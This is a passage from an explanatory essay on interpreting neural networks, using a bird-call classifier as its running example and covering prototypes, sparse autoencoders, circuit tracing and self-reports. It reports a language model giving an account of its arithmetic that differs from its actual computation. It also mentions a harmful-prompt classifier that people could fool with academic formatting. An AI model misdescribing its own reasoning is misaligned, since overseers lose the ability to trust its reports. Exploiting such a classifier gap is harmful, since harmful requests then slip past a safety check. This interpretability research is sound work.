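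The species score is exactly the weighted sum of its similarities, so the prototypes explain the decision at that step, but they don't explain why the network rates two sounds as similar. The activations it compares come from a frozen network with tens of millions of parameters, and two clips could be close because of their speed, their harshness or the same microphone hiss.

People often don't see the resemblance. *HIVE* (2021) compared human ratings with the scores of ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and found a correlation of only 0.06. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of prototypes and matching picture regions, and found about 40% of ProtoPNet's pairs close in concept. The best method tested reached 43%. A review, *This looks like what?* (2025), shows ProtoTree giving similarity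 scores of 0.96 and above to patches that look unrelated, and describes the problem as unresolved.

Newer work has only partly addressed the problem. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people whether the pictures illustrating a learned part showed the same thing. On bird photographs, they found its parts significantly more consistent than those of two competing methods. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to heart recordings, argues that researchers must measure the match with human judgement separately for each model. Seven medical students rated its explanations, and they did not necessarily prefer the more accurate model's prototypes. A useful test of AudioProtoPNet would be to play birders the matching sounds, ask whether they hear a likeness, and then alter the call to find out which property the similarity depends on.

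### A sentence to go with the label

The birdwatcher's reason is a phrase, and a language-generating network can easily produce one. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of explanation such a phrase might give. An introspection explanation describes how the model reached its output, for example that a certain filter had a high activation. A justification explains why the evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a western grebe because it has a red eye. They chose to generate justifications, which they thought more useful to people who don't know how the system works.

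The system takes a photograph's features and the species that a classifier has already predicted, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned from descriptions that people had written of the CUB photographs. Training also rewarded sentences from which another network could guess the species, so "red eye" received a higher reward than "white bird". Training never compared the sentences with the classifier's calculation.

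Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019), in *FLEX*, show what can go wrong. The earlier system gave the same sentence for two photographs of a sparrow, citing black streaks on the crown, although the crown streaks were visible in only one of them. They also tested a classifier on a photograph of a cardinal, which people tell by its black cheek patch. Covering the patch lowered the classifier's confidence from 96% to 77%, but covering the crown lowered it to 67%. A sentence about the cheek would have been true of the bird and still given the less important reason. (This is one photograph, and the size of the covered area may matter.)

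FLEX aims to make the sentence reflect the calculation more closely. It finds the groups of units that contributed most to the label, links each group to the word that most often occurs with it in human descriptions, and steers the sentence generator towards those words. Wickramanayake and colleagues checked how many of the relevant words for the most important body part appeared in the sentence. FLEX scored 17.9%, a small gain over the 15.7% scored by the system from 2016. The check uses a Grad-CAM heat map to identify the important part, so it can confirm that a sentence mentions the head but not that the colour of the head mattered.

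A sentence writer trained on field guides would probably produce "harsh, fast and level in pitch" for any clip labelled as a falcon, even if wind against the cliffs had caused the label. This could be an excellent justification, because it gives the planning officer something to listen for, but it would be no evidence about how Perch chose the label.

### Building the reason into the network

Cynthia Rudin, whose lab at Duke University developed ProtoPNet, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models when the stakes are high instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Heinrich and colleagues summarise her reasoning: a method that explains a finished network often approximates it with something simpler, which may not match what the network computes. In an interpretable model, the explanation is part of the computation. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less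 accurate. AudioProtoPNet's results support this, although the bird bottlenecks lost between 2 and 7 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues had already made the practical objection that rebuilding takes a lot of work for someone who has a working model. A more serious objection is that interpretable models tend to be interpretable only near the output. Readers can inspect how AudioProtoPNet adds up similarities, but it computes them with the same network as the opaque model it is compared with. A bottleneck's units can also have clear names but respond to something other than what the names describe. Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations therefore applies to the names and prototypes too, since someone still has to check that they describe what the network does.

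Rebuilding a network also can't explain a decision that another network has already made. Heinrich and colleagues point out that one can attach a prototype layer to an existing frozen network to study it. This shows which sounds can be distinguished from the network's activations, but the network's original output layer may use those activations differently.

Rudin's advice still seems right for a planning office that is choosing a classifier. With a prototype model, the quarry's owner could at least listen to the recordings a falcon score was based on and object if they were mostly wind. The advice does not help anyone who already has a label from Perch and wants to know the reason for it.

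### When the words run out

All these methods depend on people having the right concepts. The 37.5% result suggests that 112 attributes are not enough to identify 200 bird species as well as a network does, though a longer list might be. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of a deeper problem. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that are too small for people to notice but cause a network to give the wrong label.

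In one experiment, researchers altered a training photograph, say of a dog, very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then relabelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a subset of ImageNet |
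|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the bottom row, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and these must resemble patterns that also occur in normal photographs and indicate the class. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they are useful for prediction but a very small change can reverse them.

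They conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people. The experiment shows that people don't notice the patterns at their natural strength, but this doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because researchers might be able to amplify the patterns, study them and name them. Some may already be partly visible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people did better than chance on most adversarial images when they had to choose which label a computer would give them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that some adversarial examples exploit only blind spots in one network's weights. These examples would not help a second network classify normal photographs, so they can't account for the results in the table.

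Training can also reduce the problem. Ilyas and colleagues made another version of the data that kept mainly the features used by a network that resists small changes. Ordinary training on this data produced a network that was accurate on normal photographs and much harder to fool. They infer that making networks interpretable requires building human preferences into training, which is close to Rudin's position.

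These experiments used photographs, and Perch may not depend on anything comparable in sound. But early bird-sound classifiers lost accuracy by measuring only properties people had named, which suggests that some useful properties have no names.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), the philosopher Florian Boge is reluctant to grant that networks have concepts, which he takes to be stable, open to revision and possible to combine in new ways. He argues that they develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve many of the functions a concept serves for a person but fail in some circumstances. An example would be a part of Perch that responded to fast repetition in most calls but failed to when the notes were unusually quiet.

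A proxy might also stand in for a concept that no person has. Boge uses the name "Actually Smart Hans" for a network that gets the right answers from a real regularity scientists can't recognise, unlike the horse Clever Hans, which got them from an irrelevant cue. One of his examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It was far more accurate than its competitors but didn't directly improve anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence determines its shape. Boge argues that this may happen, not that it must.

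Perch could label falcons correctly by using a background cue, such as wind against cliffs, or a real property of the call that no birder has described. Its labels alone might not show which. Recordings from places where falcons nest on church towers would help to separate the two, because the wind cue should fail there. If Perch still labeled the falcons correctly, that would suggest it uses a property of the call, but people would still have no name for that property.

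Boge writes only that no human being has the relevant concept "yet", and people could acquire it, as they did with high-low frequency detectors. But until someone notices the property, nobody can supply the example clips that TCAV needs, the labels that a concept bottleneck needs or the word that a sentence writer needs.

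## Can the missing vocabulary be extracted from the network?

A sparse autoencoder searches a network's activations for recurring patterns, which people name afterwards. Because nobody has to notice a property first, it is probably the best existing way to find one that birders have no word for.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for taking a network apart: split it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They consider single units poor parts because many are polysemantic, and they consider whole layers too coarse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that sparse autoencoders have become a standard tool for finding better parts, but it also spends several pages on how they fail.

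### Learning a dictionary

The toy layer that stored chatter, hoot and croak as three directions in two units was easy to read because we chose the directions ourselves. Nobody knows the directions in Perch, so a sparse autoencoder has to infer them from the activations alone.

It is a small second network with two halves. The encoder takes the activations of one layer, h, and gives a strength to every entry in a large dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations:

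z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Here z is the list of strengths, ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and each column of W_out is the direction of one entry. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the layer. For Perch's 1,536 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large would have 12,288 entries.

Training leaves the original network alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to reduce this loss:

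loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of all strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on using entries, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than the layer has units could reconstruct the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a clip contains one hoot, so the toy layer's activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that includes the hoot direction rebuilds them with one entry at strength 1, for a loss of 0.1. A dictionary with separate entries for each unit going up and each unit going down also rebuilds them perfectly, but it needs two entries, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a loss of 0.137. Training therefore favours the hoot direction, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for hoots. This works because hoots usually occur without chatter or croaks.

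As a side effect, the penalty favors strengths that are slightly too low. At strength 0.95, the hoot entry leaves a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but incurs a penalty of only 0.095, so the total, 0.0975, is slightly lower than at the correct strength of 1. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150, and set the others to zero. Another common fault is dead entries, which almost never become active and can make up 10% to 50% of a badly tuned dictionary.

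### How an entry gets its name

Each entry in a finished dictionary is an unlabelled direction with a record of when it was active. Researchers label entries the same way they label single units, usually by having a language model describe the inputs that activate each entry most, and the method has the same weaknesses.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, adapted it to sound. They joined the moments when an entry was active into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe each clip, and had a language model combine the captions. This produced labels that were not in the data's list, such as "birds chirping" and "high-pitched beeping". But an entry for the spoken syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. Similarly, a captioning model without a good vocabulary for bird calls might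 label an entry specific to falcons "a bird is calling".

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) turned an entry's strength up or down and rebuilt the picture from the altered activations to show what changed. This mostly added information that the top examples don't give. The top examples show the contexts in which an entry is active, while the altered pictures help to isolate the property it controls. For example, if an entry's top clips were all falcons calling in wind, turning it down might show whether it stood for the falcon or the wind. Doing this for Perch would require a second program that turns activations back into sound.

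### From text to birds to sound

The first results came from language models. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 entries. These included entries for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, most of which could not be seen in individual units. A human rater who wasn't told which were entries and which were units found the entries much easier to interpret. Artificially activating an entry also changed the model's text in predictable ways. The company concluded that the main remaining obstacle was engineering rather than science.

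By mid-2024 researchers had successfully trained dictionaries on models with billions of parameters, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry in the Sonnet dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. OpenAI trained a dictionary on GPT-4.

One of the better tests in vision used bird photographs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a dictionary of 24,576 entries for one layer of CLIP, the model that could be misled by a paper label on an apple. When the researchers selected a blue jay's blue feathers, they found entries that were consistently active on similar colours in other pictures. They then changed the entries for beak shape or plumage colour while leaving other traits alone, and the predicted species changed accordingly. This is close to the explanation a birder would want, because it shows that the label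 depends on a property that can be named, but it doesn't show how much of the decision such properties account for.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a convolutional classifier trained to recognise aircraft types, which is a network more like Perch. Sharma trained the dictionary on the last stage before the scores, then suppressed entries to see which aircraft scores changed. Some entries were still polysemantic.

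Aparin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 6,144 entries on every layer of two speech models, HuBERT and OpenAI's Whisper. Some entries were active for laughter, whispering or sneezing. No single entry reliably separated animal sounds from everything else, which they take to mean that this concept is spread over several entries. A speaker's accent was spread even more widely. A fairly small share of the entries was enough to identify it, but removing all trace of it required suppressing about 2,000.

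*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to a birder's vocabulary, because it links entries from sound-generating models to pitch, loudness and timbre. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) looks for the smallest set of components behind a sound model's decisions. Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for Perch or BirdNET, so we can only guess what one would find.

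### Adding up one decision

A dictionary only lists possible terms. To explain one label, someone has to connect the entries active on that clip to the score.

At Perch's last layer this would be easy, because the falcon score is a weighted sum of activations. If the activations are a sum of entries plus a leftover, then so is the score. Setting constants aside,

falcon score = Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · w) + e · w

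where zᵢ is the strength of entry i, dᵢ is its direction, w is the list of falcon weights, and e is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

A dictionary can rebuild a layer almost perfectly and still miss a noticeable part of a decision, as the toy falcon network shows. Its hidden units had activations of 1.14 and 0.42, with falcon weights of 2 and −1. Suppose a dictionary has two entries with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the encoder gives them strengths of 1.0 and 0.3. The rebuilt activations are 1.04 and 0.42, and the squared error is less than 1% of the activations' squared size. The two entries contribute 1.00 and 0.66 to the falcon score, and the leftover contributes the remaining 0.20, or 11% of the score.

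This sum covers only the last step. If an entry for "rapid chatter" contributed most, a sparse autoencoder can't show what activated it, because it describes the activations at one point and not the calculation that led to them. A transcoder is a variant that learns to imitate that calculation by predicting the output of one stage of the network from its input, using a dictionary with few active entries. Researchers can then follow the connections from earlier entries to later ones.

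*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended this to whole language models. Such models alternate between layers of ordinary units, which process each word separately, and attention layers, which move information between words. The paper replaced all the ordinary units with a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry can contribute to its own layer and every later one. The resulting "replacement model" chose the same next word as the original, an 18-layer model, in about 50% of cases. The test left out easy words, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

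To explain a single output, they corrected the replacement model's errors and kept the original's attention patterns fixed. On that one input, the corrected model matches the original exactly. They then drew an attribution graph, in which each active entry is a point and each line shows how much one entry contributes to another:

contribution = activation of the earlier entry × connection weight

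The contributions to an entry add up to its total input. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which contribute to other entries but are themselves unexplained.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, entries for Dallas activated entries for Texas, which combined with entries for "capital" to produce Austin. There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested this on the model itself, and when they suppressed the Texas entries and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is the kind of explanation the subject needs, because the intermediate step has a name and changing it changes the output.

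Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Measurements also show that the extracted entries leave part of the network's computation unexplained. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the small model with 10 million entries, and 21.7% in Haiku with 30 million. Ameisen and colleagues also score whole graphs for completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of the important contributions that come from entries rather than error nodes. Replacement is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input. One graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so nearly two fifths of the influence on the answer traced back to an error node instead of the input.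 In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some of the most interesting steps out of the graph. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it did so because an entry marked B as the answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added attention to the graphs. A convolutional network such as Perch would not have this particular problem.

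Others can now check these results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made software for drawing the graphs available for several open models. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old language model, using a task that researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model must continue with a later year. Goodfire got a word match of 59% and found entries that favoured larger numbers. But the effect of one leading entry hardly depended on the starting year, unlike that of the units earlier researchers had studied. It could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The transcoder may have split up the calculation differently from the network, or the entries may make sense only together.

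### Two runs, two dictionaries

If a dictionary listed the terms a network really uses, a second dictionary trained on the same network should list the same terms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model truly uses.

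Aparin and colleagues report better agreement for sound, with over 50% of entries recurring, but their figures vary widely by layer. In HuBERT, about 7% of entries recurred in the first layer, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. HuBERT and Whisper shared at most 3% of entries in the layers listed. That may be because the two models learned different tasks, but it means a vocabulary worked out for BirdNET might be of little use for Perch.

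Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in a new dictionary. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict outputs, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. Groups of unstable entries also tended to span the same few dimensions each time, even though the individual entries differed.

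So a careful researcher could train several dictionaries for Perch and use only the entries that recur. This would probably help with common properties such as harshness. It might not help with a sound that only falcons make, because falcons are absent from almost every clip and rare entries tend to be the unstable ones. (Whether two different but equally good accounts can both be right is a separate question.)

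### No right size

In 2023, Anthropic treated dictionary size as a way to adjust the level of detail, with a small dictionary giving a coarse view and a large one a finer view. This is a problem because larger dictionaries break up the coarser terms as well as adding detail.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a dictionary entry that was active on all of them, but each entry covered only some. The larger the dictionary, the less general its entries seemed to be, an effect called feature splitting. To recover a term like "say *during*", the researchers had to group entries by hand.

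Feature absorption is worse for our purposes because it makes general terms miss some of the cases they should cover. Suppose one direction stands for harshness and another, perpendicular to it, stands for some detail found only in falcon calls. A falcon call has both at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, using two separate entries gives a penalty of 0.2. A single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of only 0.141. The penalty therefore favors a dictionary that has a combined "harsh falcon" entry and leaves the "harsh" entry inactive whenever a falcon calls. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same effect using a hypothetical entry for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

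Someone reading the active entries for our falcon call would then not find "harsh" and might wrongly conclude that harshness played no part. Nothing in the list would reveal the mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a way to check for this by training a probe for harshness and looking for clips where the probe responds but the entry does not. The check works only for properties that somebody has already thought of.

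Some researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels of detail, so that "harsh" and "harsh falcon" could both be active. Others retrain the network so that its activations have to be sums of dictionary entries, in some cases entries whose directions are at right angles to each other. This makes the entries recoverable, but it also changes the network that needed explaining.

### Good labels from an untrained network

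In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding what networks have learned should find nothing in it.

This is probably because the inputs have their own structure, and a random network preserves some of it. An entry that is active on a single word is easy to label even if the network does nothing useful with that word. An untrained Perch would probably also yield entries for loud clips or low rumbles. Like a long trace, a clear label is therefore not evidence of learning.

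Changing an entry and observing the output is a much better test. In an untrained network, changing an entry for plumage colour would not reliably turn one correctly predicted species into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing whether removing an entry removes the concept from the network's responses, whether activating the entry alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is limited to that concept. The Dallas experiment does reasonably well by this standard, though it is a hand-picked case.

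### Would something simpler do?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had been one of the main developers of sparse autoencoders, reported in March 2025 that they gave disappointing results in detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Simple linear probes did better than classifiers built from dictionary entries, especially on kinds of message absent from the training data. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it argued for a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers choose a concrete problem and judge each method by whether it helps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now lists pragmatic interpretability as one of six research directions, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at a complete account.

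The result counts strongly against using a dictionary to detect something one can already define. A birder who wants to know whether Perch represents speed would do better to collect fast and slowed-down calls and train a probe. The result is weaker evidence against using a dictionary to find things nobody has defined. Aparin and colleagues recount an example in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on dictionary entries to recognise prompts about biological weapons. They discovered that it treated academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and that people could exploit this to get harmful prompts past it. A dictionary for Perch might similarly reveal that it relies on the sound of wind against cliffs, even if nobody had suspected this.

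Entries can also be useful for controlling a model. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech in recordings that contain none. By adjusting 100 entries, Aparin and colleagues cut these false detections by 70%, while the share of wrong words in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment made 98.4% of the words wrong. This shows that the entries affect the model's output, but adjusting 100 of them at once hardly explains how the model reaches a decision.

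### Dividing the weights instead

Some researchers think the problem comes from dividing up activations, which depend partly on the inputs someone chooses. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights, which training produced. It writes them as a sum of simple components, chosen so that on any given input most can be removed without changing the output. The components that can't be removed are the ones the network used on that input.

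In the toy falcon network, for example, the second hidden unit was at zero for the smoother call, so deleting all of that unit's weights would leave both scores unchanged, whereas deleting them for the original call would change the result. A component here is one unit, but in a real network it could be spread across many units, which is how the method is meant to get around superposition.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others introduced one version in early 2025 and a more stable one a few months later. Both versions recovered the right components in small networks whose workings were already known. The components add up to the actual network, which avoids the need for a separate replacement model that might work differently. The components still need names, though, and an account of a full-sized classifier would need a great many components.

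In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took a different route. They trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they isolated circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Some were small enough to describe completely. In the circuit for closing strings, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones.

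These circuits are probably the clearest examples so far of a full explanation in named steps, but such models need far more computing power to reach the same ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups weight-sparse training with methods that make a network interpretable by design. Like a prototype network, a sparse bird classifier couldn't explain a label that Perch has already given.

Ordinary networks may also contain smaller circuits than their size suggests. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looked for the connections an image model needs to recognise each class of object, and kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tries Anthropic's design on image models of the same type. This design could supply the names that connections alone lack.

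### How a falcon graph would measure up

An explanation of the falcon label should be faithful, short, written in usable terms and good for prediction. A dictionary for Perch would have an advantage in faithfulness because the last layer only adds up contributions. A researcher could therefore state exactly how much of this call's falcon score came from named entries and how much came from what the dictionary left out. Errors would accumulate further back in the network.

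Length trades off directly against coverage. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for an invented acronym, to several sizes:

| Entries and other points kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

All of these are tiny compared with a trace, but a birdwatcher would struggle even with 27 points, and an account of that size omits more than two fifths of the important contributions. Grouping similar entries, which is usually done by hand, shortens the account further. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes software that does the grouping automatically. On two questions about capital cities, the software's simplified graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

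Sound classifiers may allow shorter accounts than speech models do. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven sound models in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. In one, CLAP-HTSAT, the evidence for a label was in about eight entries on average, few enough for an engineer to work with. In the speech models, the evidence was spread over more entries, and those entries were more polysemantic.

The terms are less dependable than the arithmetic. Batra and colleagues also found that a transcoder could predict up to 99.8% of the variation in a model's next layer while, in one version of Whisper, none of the connections it found were specific to a single class of sound. A good fit doesn't guarantee terms that anyone can use. Even with plain addition, where every input can be listed, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled entries. For example, they labelled one as responding to any sum ending in 5,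 when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Mistakes about the texture of a bird call would be much harder to catch.

Some of the birdwatcher's words may also have no good counterpart in the network. *Beyond task performance* measured which properties of a sound can be recovered from animal-sound models. Loudness was the easiest, with 76% of its variation explained, and pitch was the hardest, with 33%. The measurements were designed for speech and may work poorly for bird calls. Still, a dictionary can only include what is in the activations, so it is less likely to have an entry for "level in pitch" than for "loud".

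Predictions are fairly accurate over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one entry and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates ranked the effects fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects already differed one layer later, and the differences grew considerably with each further layer. Someone could probably predict how removing a "fast repetition" entry would affect the next few entries, but would have to run Perch to be sure of the effect on the label.

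The word "level" is also hard to recover from a graph, because a graph shows only the active entries, and an entry for rising pitch would be inactive on a level call. In the toy network, the lack of a rise was the main reason for the label when the falcon call was compared with a jay-like call, yet a graph of the falcon call alone would leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem when Haiku's "can't answer" entries became inactive for famous names, and they detected the change by comparing pairs of prompts. For the falcon, that would mean drawing a second graph, for a jay, and looking for entries that are missing from the first.

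## Can a person or a model put the reason into words?

Given the trouble with dictionaries and graphs, a reader may object that nobody asks a birdwatcher for this much explanation. People recognise things without knowing how. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out in 2018 that people can't explain exactly how they decide whether a scribble is the digit 2, an example that appears in Jessica Hullman's *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021). Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, went further at a talk in Sydney. Peng's *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) quotes him as saying that people decide first and explain when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Norvig suggested that machine learning might end up in the same place, with one system producing the answer and a second learning to explain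 it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick a face out of a thousand without being able to say how. But he also described a police kit of printed noses, mouths and other features, which lets witnesses communicate much more of what they know by putting together a fair likeness. They still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a printed one. So people can't explain their reasons partly because they lack the terms, and better terms can help them explain more.

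### Stockings and swapped photographs

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one experiment, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

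Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a later experiment that is harder to dispute. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the rejected photograph before asking for their reasons. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Their explanations were much like the ones people gave for their real choices.

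Despite these results, some of what people report about themselves may still be accurate. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. Some of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, so the percentages can't prove any one denial false. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what a person was attending to from explanations that need further inference. The birdwatcher's statement "I noticed that the call was harsh" is a report of the first kind and may well be reliable. But "I called it a falcon because it was harsh" is an inference about causes, and the birdwatcher may be no better at making it than the shoppers were.

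### Is it unfair to ask more of Perch?

Hullman's co-blogger Keith O'Rourke, whom she quotes and partly agrees with, thinks that people's inability to explain their own decisions doesn't excuse an uninterpretable model. He argues that human thought may always be too complex to understand, but that a prediction model is an abstraction, like a triangle on a plane, and people can work out what an abstraction implies. The conclusion seems right, but the argument suits small models better than Perch. In Perch, people can easily understand only single units, and Hullman questions whether thinking about single units helps anyone understand a whole network. She adds that a person who can't say why something is a 2 might still guess which mental process was responsible, which at least gives someone looking for a fault a place to start.

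Philosophers have argued about whether this is a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues held in 2019 that people often ask more of algorithms than of each other. A judge gives reasons without disclosing what went on in the judge's brain, and they thought machine explanations should aim for the same level. Uwe Peters later replied that people who give a reason in public tend to act on it afterwards, partly because others hold them to it, so a reason that began as a guess can become true of later decisions. Machine explanations lack this effect. A birder who says "falcon, because it was fast" will probably hesitate over the next slow call, but writing an explanation of Perch's decision doesn't change its weights. Peng makes a related objection to Norvig, that there are established ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but no agreement on who answers for a machine's.

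Perch fails even the lower standard because it outputs no reason. The birder's phrase may poorly describe what happened in the birder's head, but it names properties of the call that other people can check. A second birder can replay the recording and hear whether it was harsh, and a beginner can listen for the same thing next time. Anyone who doubts that speed mattered can play the birder slowed-down calls and see when the answer changes. The same experiment works on Perch, so both can be tested equally strictly, but only the birder has suggested which property to change.

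### Carrying the one

Language models can at least answer when asked for their reasons. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their attribution graph showed a different calculation. Some entries computed an approximate total, near 92, while others determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

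Anthropic plausibly suggested that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. The model was therefore roughly in the position Norvig described, where one process produces a correct answer and another produces a respectable explanation.

Jack Lindsey later tested whether models can ever report their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The text did not reveal the concept, so a model could name it only by drawing on the altered activations. Models sometimes named it, but the best one did so only about a fifth of the time.

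*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would get the same score for noticing as one that could detect the change itself. The objection is weaker when the model names the right concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids free-form answers by asking a model to report where an alteration is, and identifies internal components that influence both whether it reports one and which position it gives. This is good evidence of a causal link between an implanted state and a report, but it falls far short of showing that a model can accurately explain an ordinary decision.

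Evidence on whether models can report their ordinary states is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their verdicts matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate an internal state on a numerical scale disturbs that state.

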